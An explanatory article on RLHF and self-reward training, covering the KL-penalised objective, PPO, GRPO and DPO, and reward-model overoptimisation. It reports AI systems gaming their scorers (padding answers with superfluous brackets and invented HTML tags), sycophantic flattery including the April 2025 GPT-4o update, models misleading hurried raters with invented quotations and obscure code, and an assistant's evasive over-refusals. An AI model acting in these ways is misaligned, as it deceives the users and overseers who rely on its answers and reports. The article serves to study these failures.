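# Self-reward and RLHF: training language models on their own scores under a KL constraint

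## How RLHF and self-reward work

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. The model writes answers, a second model, trained on human comparisons of answers, scores them, and a learning algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Self-reward uses the same process but takes the scores from the model being trained, or from a copy of it. Both methods usually add a penalty for drifting away from an earlier version of the model. Engineers measure this drift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

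RLHF is the older of the two methods. Researchers applied it to simulated robots and Atari games in 2017 and to text summarisation soon after, and in 2022 OpenAI's InstructGPT extended it to the full range of customers' instructions. RLHF is limited by its need for human judgement. Labelling costs money, and reliable labels are hard to get at any price in fields where a model matches or surpasses the experts. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) gives this shortage as the reason for the growing interest in rewards that need no human labels.

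A language model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying these probabilities along an output gives the probability of the whole output, so the model is a *policy*, written π(y|x), the probability of output y given prompt x. A *trajectory* is one complete output. For a chatbot, this is an answer with any reasoning that precedes it, and for a software agent, it is the whole run of actions. The *reward* r(x,y) is a number assigned to the trajectory by a *scorer*. Often the reward comes only at the last token, so an answer of several hundred tokens gets a single number, which doesn't show which tokens deserve the credit. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) attributes this difficulty to the sparseness of the reward. The score is also only a proxy for true quality, and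 an output can score well without being good.

### InstructGPT: from comparisons to scores

OpenAI started from GPT-3, which had learned to predict the next token of internet text rather than to do what a user asks. To train it to follow requests, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, choosing them by a screening test. They then worked in three steps.

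The labellers first wrote demonstrations, which are good answers for GPT-3 to imitate. The training set for this step had about 13,000 prompts. Supervised learning on it produced a model that already followed instructions, though imperfectly, and this model later serves as the reference policy.

Next, labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four answers contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the data held somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairwise comparisons. Labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time (plus or minus 1.5 points), where chance would give 50%. A separate group, who had produced no training data, agreed among themselves 77.3% of the time. To save money, most comparisons had only one labeller, so a second labeller would have reversed a good share of the preferences in the data.

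A ranking is not yet a reward. To turn one into the other, the team trained a reward model on the assumption, which goes back to a 1952 paper by the statisticians Bradley and Terry, that every answer has a hidden score and that the gap between two scores fixes the odds of one beating the other:

P(y_w beats y_l) = σ( r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here y_w is the answer the labeller preferred and y_l the one that lost. A gap of zero means even odds, and a gap of one point means a 73% chance that the higher-scoring answer wins. Training minimises the average, over all pairs, of

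loss = −log σ( r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) )

If the reward model scores both answers equally, the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the preferred answer scores two points higher and rises to 2.13 if it scores two points lower. Most of the learning therefore comes from pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it. Because the zero point is arbitrary, Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scale so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged zero.

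The reward model had 6 billion parameters. The team used it for policies of every size up to 175 billion parameters because training a 175-billion-parameter reward model was unstable. In a cross-validation test, reward models correctly predicted the choices of labellers in their training data 72.4% of the time and those of other labellers 69.6% of the time. These figures are close to the rate at which the labellers agreed with each other.

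The last step uses no human labels. The policy starts as a copy of the supervised model, answers prompts sampled from a set of 31,000 customer prompts, and receives a score from the reward model for each answer. An algorithm called PPO trains the policy to score higher, while a penalty at every token keeps it close to the supervised model. Ouyang and colleagues added this penalty because a policy that optimises hard against a reward model ends up exploiting the model's errors. Labellers preferred the resulting 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and they preferred even the 1.3-billion-parameter version to the full-sized GPT-3.

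The reward model had learned the preferences of a particular group, mostly English-speaking contractors in the United States and Southeast Asia who followed instructions written by OpenAI's researchers. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge this. Scores in RLHF reflect somebody's judgement, so a reader of any RLHF result can ask whose judgement it was.

### The KL-constrained objective and its optimum

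Both families of method share one objective. For prompts x and outputs y that the policy π produces, training looks for the policy that maximises

E[ r(x,y) ] − β · KL( π, π_ref )

The first term is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence from the reference policy π_ref, which is the average of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) over the policy's own outputs. The coefficient β sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only near the outputs it learned from, and without a penalty the policy tends to collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

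This problem has an exact solution, and the derivation is short enough to follow in full. Fix one prompt and drop x from the notation. The objective is the average, under π, of r(y) − β log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ). Dividing by −β turns the maximum into a minimum, so the task becomes to minimise the average of

log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) − r(y)/β

Since r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), it can move into the denominator:

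log( π(y) / ( π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ) )

That denominator is almost a probability distribution, except that its values need not add up to one. Call their sum Z and divide by it. The quantity to minimise is now the KL divergence between π and the rescaled distribution, minus log Z. But Z depends only on the reference and the rewards, so no choice of π can affect it, and a KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when the two distributions are identical. Hence the optimum:

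π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

The best policy is the reference model with each output's probability multiplied by a factor that increases with its reward, then rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1. Rewards and β enter only as the ratio r/β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, and a value of β from one paper means little in another with a different reward scale. An output with zero probability under the reference stays at zero whatever its reward. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the probability of a whole sequence is rarely exactly zero in a language model, but it can be extremely small, which in practice has much the same effect.

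For example, one answer to a question might have probability 0.40 under the reference model and earn reward 1, while every other answer earns 0. With β = 1, the formula multiplies 0.40 by e (about 2.72) to get 1.09 and leaves the remaining 0.60 unchanged. Rescaling the two to sum to 1 gives the answer a new probability of 1.09/1.69, or 0.64. With β = 10 its probability would rise only to 0.42, and with β = 0.1 it would rise to almost 1. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct, so with β = 1, a scorer that gives reward 1 to a mistake also raises the mistake's probability from 0.40 to 0.64.

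### What happens when the reference moves

So far the reference has been fixed. Suppose instead that once the policy gives the rewarded answer a probability of 0.64, the engineers make that policy the new reference and train again with the same β and rewards. The probability then rises from 0.64 to 0.83. Resetting the reference again and training for a third round raises it to 0.93.

| Round | Probability of the rewarded answer | KL from that round's reference | KL from the original model |
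|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.64 |

Each round multiplies the odds by the same factor, exp(r/β), so k rounds multiply them by exp(kr/β), the same as a single round with β/k. The KL penalty shrinks from round to round, as the third column shows, while the distance from the original model keeps growing. With a fixed reference and rewards between 0 and 1, no answer can end up more than exp(1/β) times as likely as it was at the start. Resetting the reference each round removes this limit, because the KL term then restricts how far the model moves in each round but not in total.

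Engineers reset the reference on purpose. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) found that in long training runs the KL term came to dominate the loss and the policy nearly stopped changing, so the reference was periodically replaced with a recent snapshot of the policy. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds a theoretical case for resets. It constructs an example in which the starting model gives the best answer at least one time in six. Plain gradient ascent, with or without a KL penalty to the starting model, first drives that answer's probability down to almost nothing, even while the average reward rises, and then needs exponentially many steps to recover. Strong regularisation combined with repeated resets avoids this, because every round is an easy problem and the gains add up. The proofs assume that the reward measures what one actually wants.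 If it is a flawed proxy, the resets that let the policy move far enough to reach the best answer also let it move far enough to settle on a wrong answer that the scorer rates highly.

The equivalence between k rounds and one round at β/k holds at the exact optimum, which real training never quite reaches, so the two can give different results in practice. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derived the same equivalence and tested it on a summarisation task, with a stronger reward model standing in for human judges. For a policy of 1 billion parameters, resetting the reference raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no lower β with a fixed reference matched this. They suggest that continuing to train after the reward levels off, before each reset,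 moves the policy into regions where the reward model is more accurate. Resets gave no advantage for one of the four policies they tried on this task, and on a broader set of instructions an ordinary KL penalty did slightly better at two of three sizes. Resets also leave the policy with no fixed constraint keeping it close to the original model.

### PPO, GRPO and DPO

No one can compute the optimum directly, because Z is a sum over every possible output. Training instead approaches it in steps, and the common algorithms differ in how they take those steps and where they put the KL term.

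InstructGPT used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). The policy generates a batch of answers, and a second network, the value model, estimates at each token how much reward is still to come. Comparing the outcome with this estimate gives each token an *advantage*, which is positive if things went better than expected, and the update makes tokens with positive advantage more likely. To get several updates out of one batch, PPO tracks the ratio between a token's probability now and its probability when the batch was generated, and clips that ratio to a narrow band around 1. If the band runs from 0.8 to 1.2, a token with positive advantage that is already 20% more likely gets no further increase from that batch. PPO includes the KL penalty in the reward by subtracting β times the log-ratio between policy and reference at every token, and adds the reward model's score at the end of the completion,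 as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. Clipping is based on how far the policy has moved from the version that generated the current batch, while the KL penalty is based on how far it has moved from the reference.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops the value model. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and an answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two answers out of eight are right and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the rewards. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping but moves the KL term from the reward to the loss. One reason, given in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025),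 the report on DeepSeek's reasoning model, is that PPO's per-token penalties add up along the answer, which may penalize length itself and discourage the long chains of reasoning that the training was meant to encourage. The KL constraint varies between GRPO implementations. The reference may be a fixed supervised checkpoint, as in the original DeepSeekMath set-up, or the current policy, as in iterative versions, and some teams omit the KL term altogether. Ackermann and colleagues list GLM-4.5 and Olmo among the models whose makers dropped it for tasks with rule-based rewards, and Kimi among those that kept it for stability.

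Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) gets rid of the reinforcement learning altogether. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula for the optimum round, so that it expresses the reward through the policy: r(x,y) = β log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z. The awkward Z depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z cancels, and what remains is a loss on the policy itself:

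loss = −log σ( β log( π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

DPO needs only pairs of answers labelled with which one is preferred, without a separate reward model or sampling during training. It has no separate KL term to remove, because β and the reference model are built into the loss, where they define the reward. At the start, the policy equals the reference, so both log-ratios are zero and each answer in a pair has a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. Each update then raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with most weight on pairs the policy ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues matched or beat PPO with DPO on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue, using models of up to 6 billion parameters. DPO's weakness is that the pairs are fixed, so as the policy changes, its training answers still come from an older model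 unless someone generates and labels new pairs.

### Self-reward changes the scorer

These algorithms all work the same way wherever the scores or verdicts come from. Pan and colleagues argue that RLHF, its variant with AI-written labels (RLAIF) and training on checkable answers differ mainly in what the reward means, and much less in the algorithm. Self-reward can therefore use PPO, GRPO or DPO unchanged, including the KL term, and replace only the scorer.

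The most flexible of the several forms of self-reward is the *prompted judge*. The model receives one of its own answers with grading instructions and writes a verdict or a mark, which the training code uses as the reward. This works for essays as well as arithmetic, but it depends on the model's ability to recognise a good answer.

In a *vote*, the policy attempts the same question many times, and every attempt that ends in the most common answer gets a reward of 1, without any judgement of the answer itself. If five of eight attempts arrive at 12 and three at 15, the five get the reward whether or not 12 is right. The method assumes that more common answers are more likely to be correct. It needs final answers that software can extract and compare, so it suits mathematics but not most writing.

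*Confidence* rewards take even less computation, since the scorer only reads the probabilities that the policy assigned while writing. He and colleagues collect several versions, including one that averages the log-probabilities of the tokens in the answer. Another, called self-certainty, averages how far each next-token distribution is from uniform, so sharply peaked predictions score well. With a *self-assigned grade*, the policy writes a number in its trajectory, and training uses that number as the reward. This is the barest form of self-reward, because only the policy's own habits keep it from declaring a high reward.

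Unlike self-reward, a verifiable reward comes from a compiler, a proof checker or a known answer, and the program that assigns it does not share the policy's errors. A vote over final answers also compares each answer with a target, but the policy supplies that target.

Scorers also differ in whether they change during training. A *frozen scorer* keeps its weights. InstructGPT's reward model was frozen while PPO ran, and a self-judging system can use a frozen copy of the starting model as its judge. The function r(x,y) then stays fixed, and the formula for the optimum applies unchanged. But a policy can learn to exploit the frozen judge's errors. One experiment by Ackermann and colleagues is close to a pure example. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics, using another copy of the same model as the judge and showing it the correct answers. Accuracy began at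 37.5%. It fell to 1.9% without any penalty and rose to 55.5% with a KL penalty. Replacing the judge with an exact rule-based check gave 72.4% under the same kind of penalty. They report only one run per setting at this model size, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 1.9% and 55.5%. Seeing the correct answer did not prevent the judge from making errors. In these experiments, a policy began adding superfluous brackets and invented HTML tags, which raised its scores.

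An *updating scorer* changes along with the policy. A vote or a confidence measure updates by default, because each new batch comes from the current policy. A prompted judge updates whenever the policy grades with its latest weights. The reward is then indexed by round, as r_1, r_2 and so on, and the optimum holds for only one round at a time. He et al. analyse majority voting as an updating scorer and show that, under assumptions they check by experiment, the policy converges on the answer it favoured at the start.

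The effect of an early scoring error depends on whether the reference stays fixed. If it does, the optimum in round k depends only on the current scores, so a wrong answer loses its boost once the scorer stops rewarding it. If engineers reset the reference to the latest policy each round, the exponents add up, and the policy moves toward a distribution proportional to π_ref(y) · exp( (r_1(y) + … + r_k(y))/β ). A point that a wrong answer earned in the first round then stays in its total in every later round, even after the scorer stops awarding it.

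## How RLHF fails under heavy optimisation

A policy that exploits the errors of its reward model is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Engineers had often seen this effect in RLHF, but nobody had measured it carefully before 2022, because each data point would have required many new human labels.

### Gold and proxy reward models

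Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by using a model in place of people. They took InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the answer that this "gold" model scored higher as the better one, and trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the labels. They then optimised a policy against a proxy. Gold scores cost almost nothing, so they could use them to track the "true" quality of the policy's answers throughout.

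They optimised in two ways, by best-of-n sampling and by reinforcement learning with PPO. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers to a prompt and the software keeps the one with the highest proxy score, leaving the policy's weights unchanged. For PPO, they mostly set the KL coefficient β to zero. The KL divergence of best-of-n from the starting policy is log n − (n−1)/n, which is 1.4 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms) for n = 10 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. For PPO, they measured the KL divergence during training.

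With both methods the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell, while the proxy score went on climbing. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that two formulas fit the gold scores well:

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b·log d)

Here R is the gain in gold score over the starting policy, and a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. Roughly, a sets how fast quality improves, and b sets how soon it stops improving. The formula for reinforcement learning is probably inaccurate very close to d = 0, where its slope approaches infinity.

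Gao and colleagues plotted their constants but did not list the values, so the table below uses round numbers, a = 1 and b = 0.2, to show the shape of the best-of-n curve.

| n | KL (nats) | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Most of the gain comes from the first ten samples. Quality peaks at d = a/2b = 2.5, or about 1,400 samples, and further samples make the answers worse. For any a and b, best-of-n returns to its starting quality when d is twice its value at the peak, which is four times the KL. The reinforcement learning curve declines more slowly and returns to its starting quality at about 7.4 times the KL of its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to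 n = 60,000.

One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When a 12-million-parameter proxy ranked the answers, the best of 10 was a sponge, which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. The best of 30,000 defined a pothole and scored 0.55 on the gold model, higher than the sponge. So the gold model is also flawed, and these curves measure how far a proxy departs from another reward model. The experiment does not measure the gap between a reward model and what people actually want, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

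### Reward-model size, data and the KL penalty

Larger reward models mainly made the decline in gold score later and gentler. In reinforcement learning, the same value of the coefficient *a* fitted every proxy size, while *b* fell smoothly as the proxy grew. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size stayed close to chance. Four passes over the same comparisons did no better than one, whereas four times as many comparisons helped a good deal. A larger policy (6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion) started with a higher gold score and had less to gain, but its score peaked at almost the same KL.

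Random noise in the proxy can't explain why the gold score falls rather than levelling off. If the proxy score were the sum of the gold score and independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, half of every extra proxy point would be real improvement. The gold score would then rise at half the expected rate but would never fall. For it to fall, the proxy's errors must get worse as the policy moves away from the answers on which the reward model trained. For instance, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Pan and colleagues describe this as a shift from interpolation to extrapolation.

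Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty did not change the gold score at any given KL. It did raise the proxy score, which widened the gap between the two. A larger penalty coefficient β made the policy settle closer to its starting point, so in effect the penalty stopped training early. They warn that the result may depend heavily on their other settings. The result is compatible with the school-mathematics experiment of Ackermann and colleagues, in which a KL penalty prevented a collapse in accuracy, because stopping training early could also have prevented the collapse.

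KL is also a poor measure for comparing optimisation methods. PPO needed much more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a safe KL limit for one method is a poor guide to a safe limit for the other. The two methods looked much more alike when compared by proxy score, and PPO reached a somewhat higher peak.

### What later experiments added

DPO also gets worse under heavy optimisation, even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tracked how often GPT-4 preferred a DPO-style model's answers to the human-written ones in the dataset. It found that the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning also fits these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline in win rate and may have made it worse.

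Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose that the achievable gain grows as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget. They treat the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and provide no information about the rest. The best of N such draws lies at most about σ√(2 log N) above the average, which gives the log M term. They also show that a policy within KL K of a reference that ignores reward can gain at most σ√(2K). The lower of the two limits applies.

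In practice, the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M. Doubling M justifies only about 0.69 nats of extra KL. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000, the range in the experiments, raises √log M by just 40%.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, against 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so for that proxy the evidence for the square root is much weaker than the evidence for the logarithm. For the larger proxies trained on clean labels, the square-root form fitted significantly better. The trend also held when about a third of the labels were reversed. But they only selected or reweighted samples from a fixed policy and used preferences supplied by a model, so nobody yet knows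 whether the rule holds for full reinforcement learning with human labels.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

In these experiments, quality declined gradually as the policy moved away from its starting point, but Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that even a tight KL limit can fail to keep a policy safe. They write the proxy reward as true quality plus an error, and show that whether the limit works depends on how often very large errors occur.

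A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose that under the reference policy one output in t³ earns a proxy reward above t, so one in a million scores above 100. If the policy changes so that one output in 100 scores above 100, while the other outputs keep their relative proportions, the average reward rises by about 1.5 and the KL divergence is 0.08. Raising the share of outputs that score above 10,000 from one in a trillion to one in 10,000 increases the average reward by the same amount, but it affects far fewer outputs and the KL divergence is smaller. The table compares this with a light-tailed case, where the share of outputs above t is e^(−t) and the average reward rises by 1.

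| Threshold t | Share raised to | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 0.082 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0017 | 1.00 |

When the reward has a heavy tail, the same trick can raise the average reward by any amount while keeping the KL arbitrarily close to zero. If the huge scores are errors, true quality hardly changes, because the policy behaves as before on nearly every prompt. In the formula for the KL-constrained optimum, the sum Z is infinite for every β, so the penalised objective has no finite optimum.

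The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may never find one. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL would both grow. They also point out that bounding the reward is a simple defence. This has a drawback when outcomes can be extreme, because a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

If the error in the reward is light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then relaxing the KL penalty provably raises true quality without bound, so overoptimisation wouldn't happen under these assumptions.

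Kwa and colleagues examined whether real reward models are heavy-tailed, using two open ones built on models of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger one's rewards for 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, hence light-tailed. Its scores on random strings of tokens were ambiguous on this point. They also searched for strings with extreme scores. The best one they found was so improbable that a policy producing it 1% of the time would diverge by 13 nats from the Llama model, while gaining less than 0.03 in average reward. These results give no sign of the catastrophic case, but they are weak evidence about other reward models, and the search covered a tiny part of the space of possible strings.

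That result doesn't explain why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the proxy's errors were not independent of true quality. They give an example in which true quality follows a bell curve and the proxy is right on average at every level of quality, but errs only on middling answers. The highest proxy scores then go to middling answers whose errors happen to raise their scores, so as selection on the proxy gets stronger, average quality eventually returns to where it started. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

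### Sycophancy

Even a reward model that matches its labels perfectly can fail, because it will reproduce any errors in them. The best-studied case is *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to endorse what the user believes even when it is false. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found sycophancy in all five AI assistants it tested. In existing preference data, people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

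*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses how optimisation affects such a bias. Suppose a prompt contains a false belief, the reference policy agrees with it 30% of the time, and agreeing answers earn a reward of 1 while correcting answers earn 0.5. By the formula for the optimum, agreement rises to 41% with β = 1 and to 98% with β = 0.1. In general, agreement increases exactly when the average of exp(r/β) is higher among agreeing answers than among correcting ones. The exponential gives disproportionate weight to high rewards, so under strong optimisation a few very highly rated flattering answers can increase agreement even where corrections score better on average. The shift is also proportional to the product of the two starting probabilities, so a model that almost never agrees with a given falsehood is hard to push into agreeing. As a remedy, the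 paper derives the smallest penalty on agreement that stops it from rising above its starting level.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) report in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that the bias toward agreement is weaker in real data than the usual account implies. They used a language model to grade answers in three sets of human preferences, and separated agreement with valid claims from agreement with invalid ones. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on pairs of answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which samples annotators from five countries. Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right.

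But the exceptions are large. On invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the more agreeable answer led by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but trailed by 2.3 points in Community Alignment. Who votes and what they are asked to judge seem to matter more than any universal taste for flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that a reward model may learn a general link between agreement and reward even from data in which the agreement was mostly deserved. Shapira and colleagues calculate that a modest gap in reward is enough to make a model favour agreement if the optimisation is strong.

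### Answers that mislead hurried raters

A policy could also learn to make its mistakes harder to spot. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 150 hours of human evaluation. In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and raters had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, a model of similar size wrote Python programs, and raters had ten minutes to decide whether each one worked. PPO trained the reading model against one of two reward models fitted to human judgements. For programming, the reward was whether a program passed the two easiest unit tests, which imitated the few simple tests that raters tended to write.

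Training barely improved correctness in any of the three set-ups, but approval rose, and raters made more mistakes.

| Set-up | Rise in approval (points) | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

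An error rate of 58.5% is worse than random guessing. The trained reading model supported its wrong answers with invented quotations and statistics, and gave more consistent arguments than before training. The trained programming model wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions, which raters found hard to read. Its faulty programs often passed all the tests raters wrote.

These figures circulated widely, but they need a serious qualification. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reading model had seen only a short opening excerpt from each story. In roughly 86 to 88% of cases, the excerpt did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models had not seen the story at all. Under these conditions, the policy could only learn to sound right. When they reran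 the original set-up, the policy chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

They then repeated the training for the general reward model with full stories and a newer Llama model, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. So the original result was fragile in more than one way. The original study's first author told them that earlier work had also withheld the full story from its human judges, but had given them other aids.

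Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the human evaluations, the task-specific reward model or the programming task, where cut-off prompts affected about a third of the problems. The programming result is therefore the stronger of the remaining results, though its reward came from unit tests and no one has repeated it with the faults repaired. Raters did accept more wrong answers from these particular models, but this is weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF produces such models. Chandna and colleagues still consider the underlying risk plausible, and they distinguish paid annotators, who supply the labels in standard RLHF, from ordinary users, whose approval has already caused trouble in a real product.

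### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about a day.

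OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. Its fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), explains that training already combined several reward signals and that the update added another, built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This is the company's own early assessment, and no published experiment isolates the effect of the thumbs data.

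The checks missed the model's sycophancy. Offline tests looked good, but none of them measured it. In a trial with a small share of users, people liked the new model, but the trial couldn't have caught the problem because it measured much the same approval that the new reward was training the model to get. Some expert testers had reported that the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI overruled them because of the user data. It has since said that it will treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release.

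### Does training still use a KL penalty?

RLHF still typically includes a KL penalty. The 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* presents it as a typical part of the method, and *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) calls it common practice, both for stability and fluency and to limit reward hacking. Practice varies more when models are trained on checkable answers. DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO for long chains of reasoning, drops the penalty, as did the training of some of the large models mentioned earlier.

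The case for dropping the KL penalty is that a model must move far from its starting point to learn a new way of reasoning, and the penalty restricts that movement. A rule that checks the final answer also has fewer errors to exploit than a reward model does, so the penalty is less necessary. Dropping it also removes the need to run a second copy of the model to compute reference probabilities.

Direct comparisons of training with and without the KL penalty mostly show small effects on the task itself. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with GRPO averaged 53.4% on five mathematics benchmarks with the penalty and 54.0% without it. Removing the penalty tends to harm the model's other abilities instead. *APO* (2025), working with models that take both images and text, found that removing it made learning faster and gave better scores on a visual mathematics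 test for most of the run. The model trained with the penalty was steadier and consistently did better on general benchmarks because it had forgotten less. *APO* also reports that without the penalty, this forgetting gradually reduced the reasoning gains. A search-ranking model in *Tool-Adaptive LLM Reranker* (2026) also lost some of its command of language and facts when it trained without a KL term.

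Results for self-reward weakly support the same conclusion. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) reports that a small KL penalty (β = 0.005) moderately reduced the collapse of a 1.5-billion-parameter model rewarded for its own certainty.

Some results that seem to support the penalty may concern a different constraint. *ReNCE* (2026) reports a noticeable drop in reasoning scores after removing what it calls a trust-region KL penalty. Trust-region penalties usually limit the size of each update, as PPO's clipping does, rather than the distance from the reference policy.

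Periodically resetting the reference policy is a compromise between keeping the KL penalty and dropping it. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses these resets to train models that reason in fewer tokens.

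## Replacing human labellers with a model in Constitutional AI and RLAIF

A reward model learns the mistakes in the human comparisons it is trained on. When crowdworkers compared answers to offensive or dangerous requests for an assistant Anthropic trained in 2022, they tended to reward evasive answers, so the assistant learned to be evasive. It often refused controversial questions, and one objectionable request could trigger canned refusals for the rest of a conversation. To correct this within RLHF, Anthropic would have had to collect new comparisons under new instructions. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, instead wrote a short list of principles and had a language model apply them. In the first stage of their method, a model rewrites its own answers, and in the second, a model compares answers in place of human labellers. The paper introduced the term RLAIF,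 reinforcement learning from AI feedback, for the second stage.

### Critique and revision

The method still started with human feedback. Bai and colleagues began with an assistant they had trained by RLHF on helpfulness comparisons alone, so it would try to answer almost anything. They gave it 182,831 prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. Crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of these, and a language model generated the rest.

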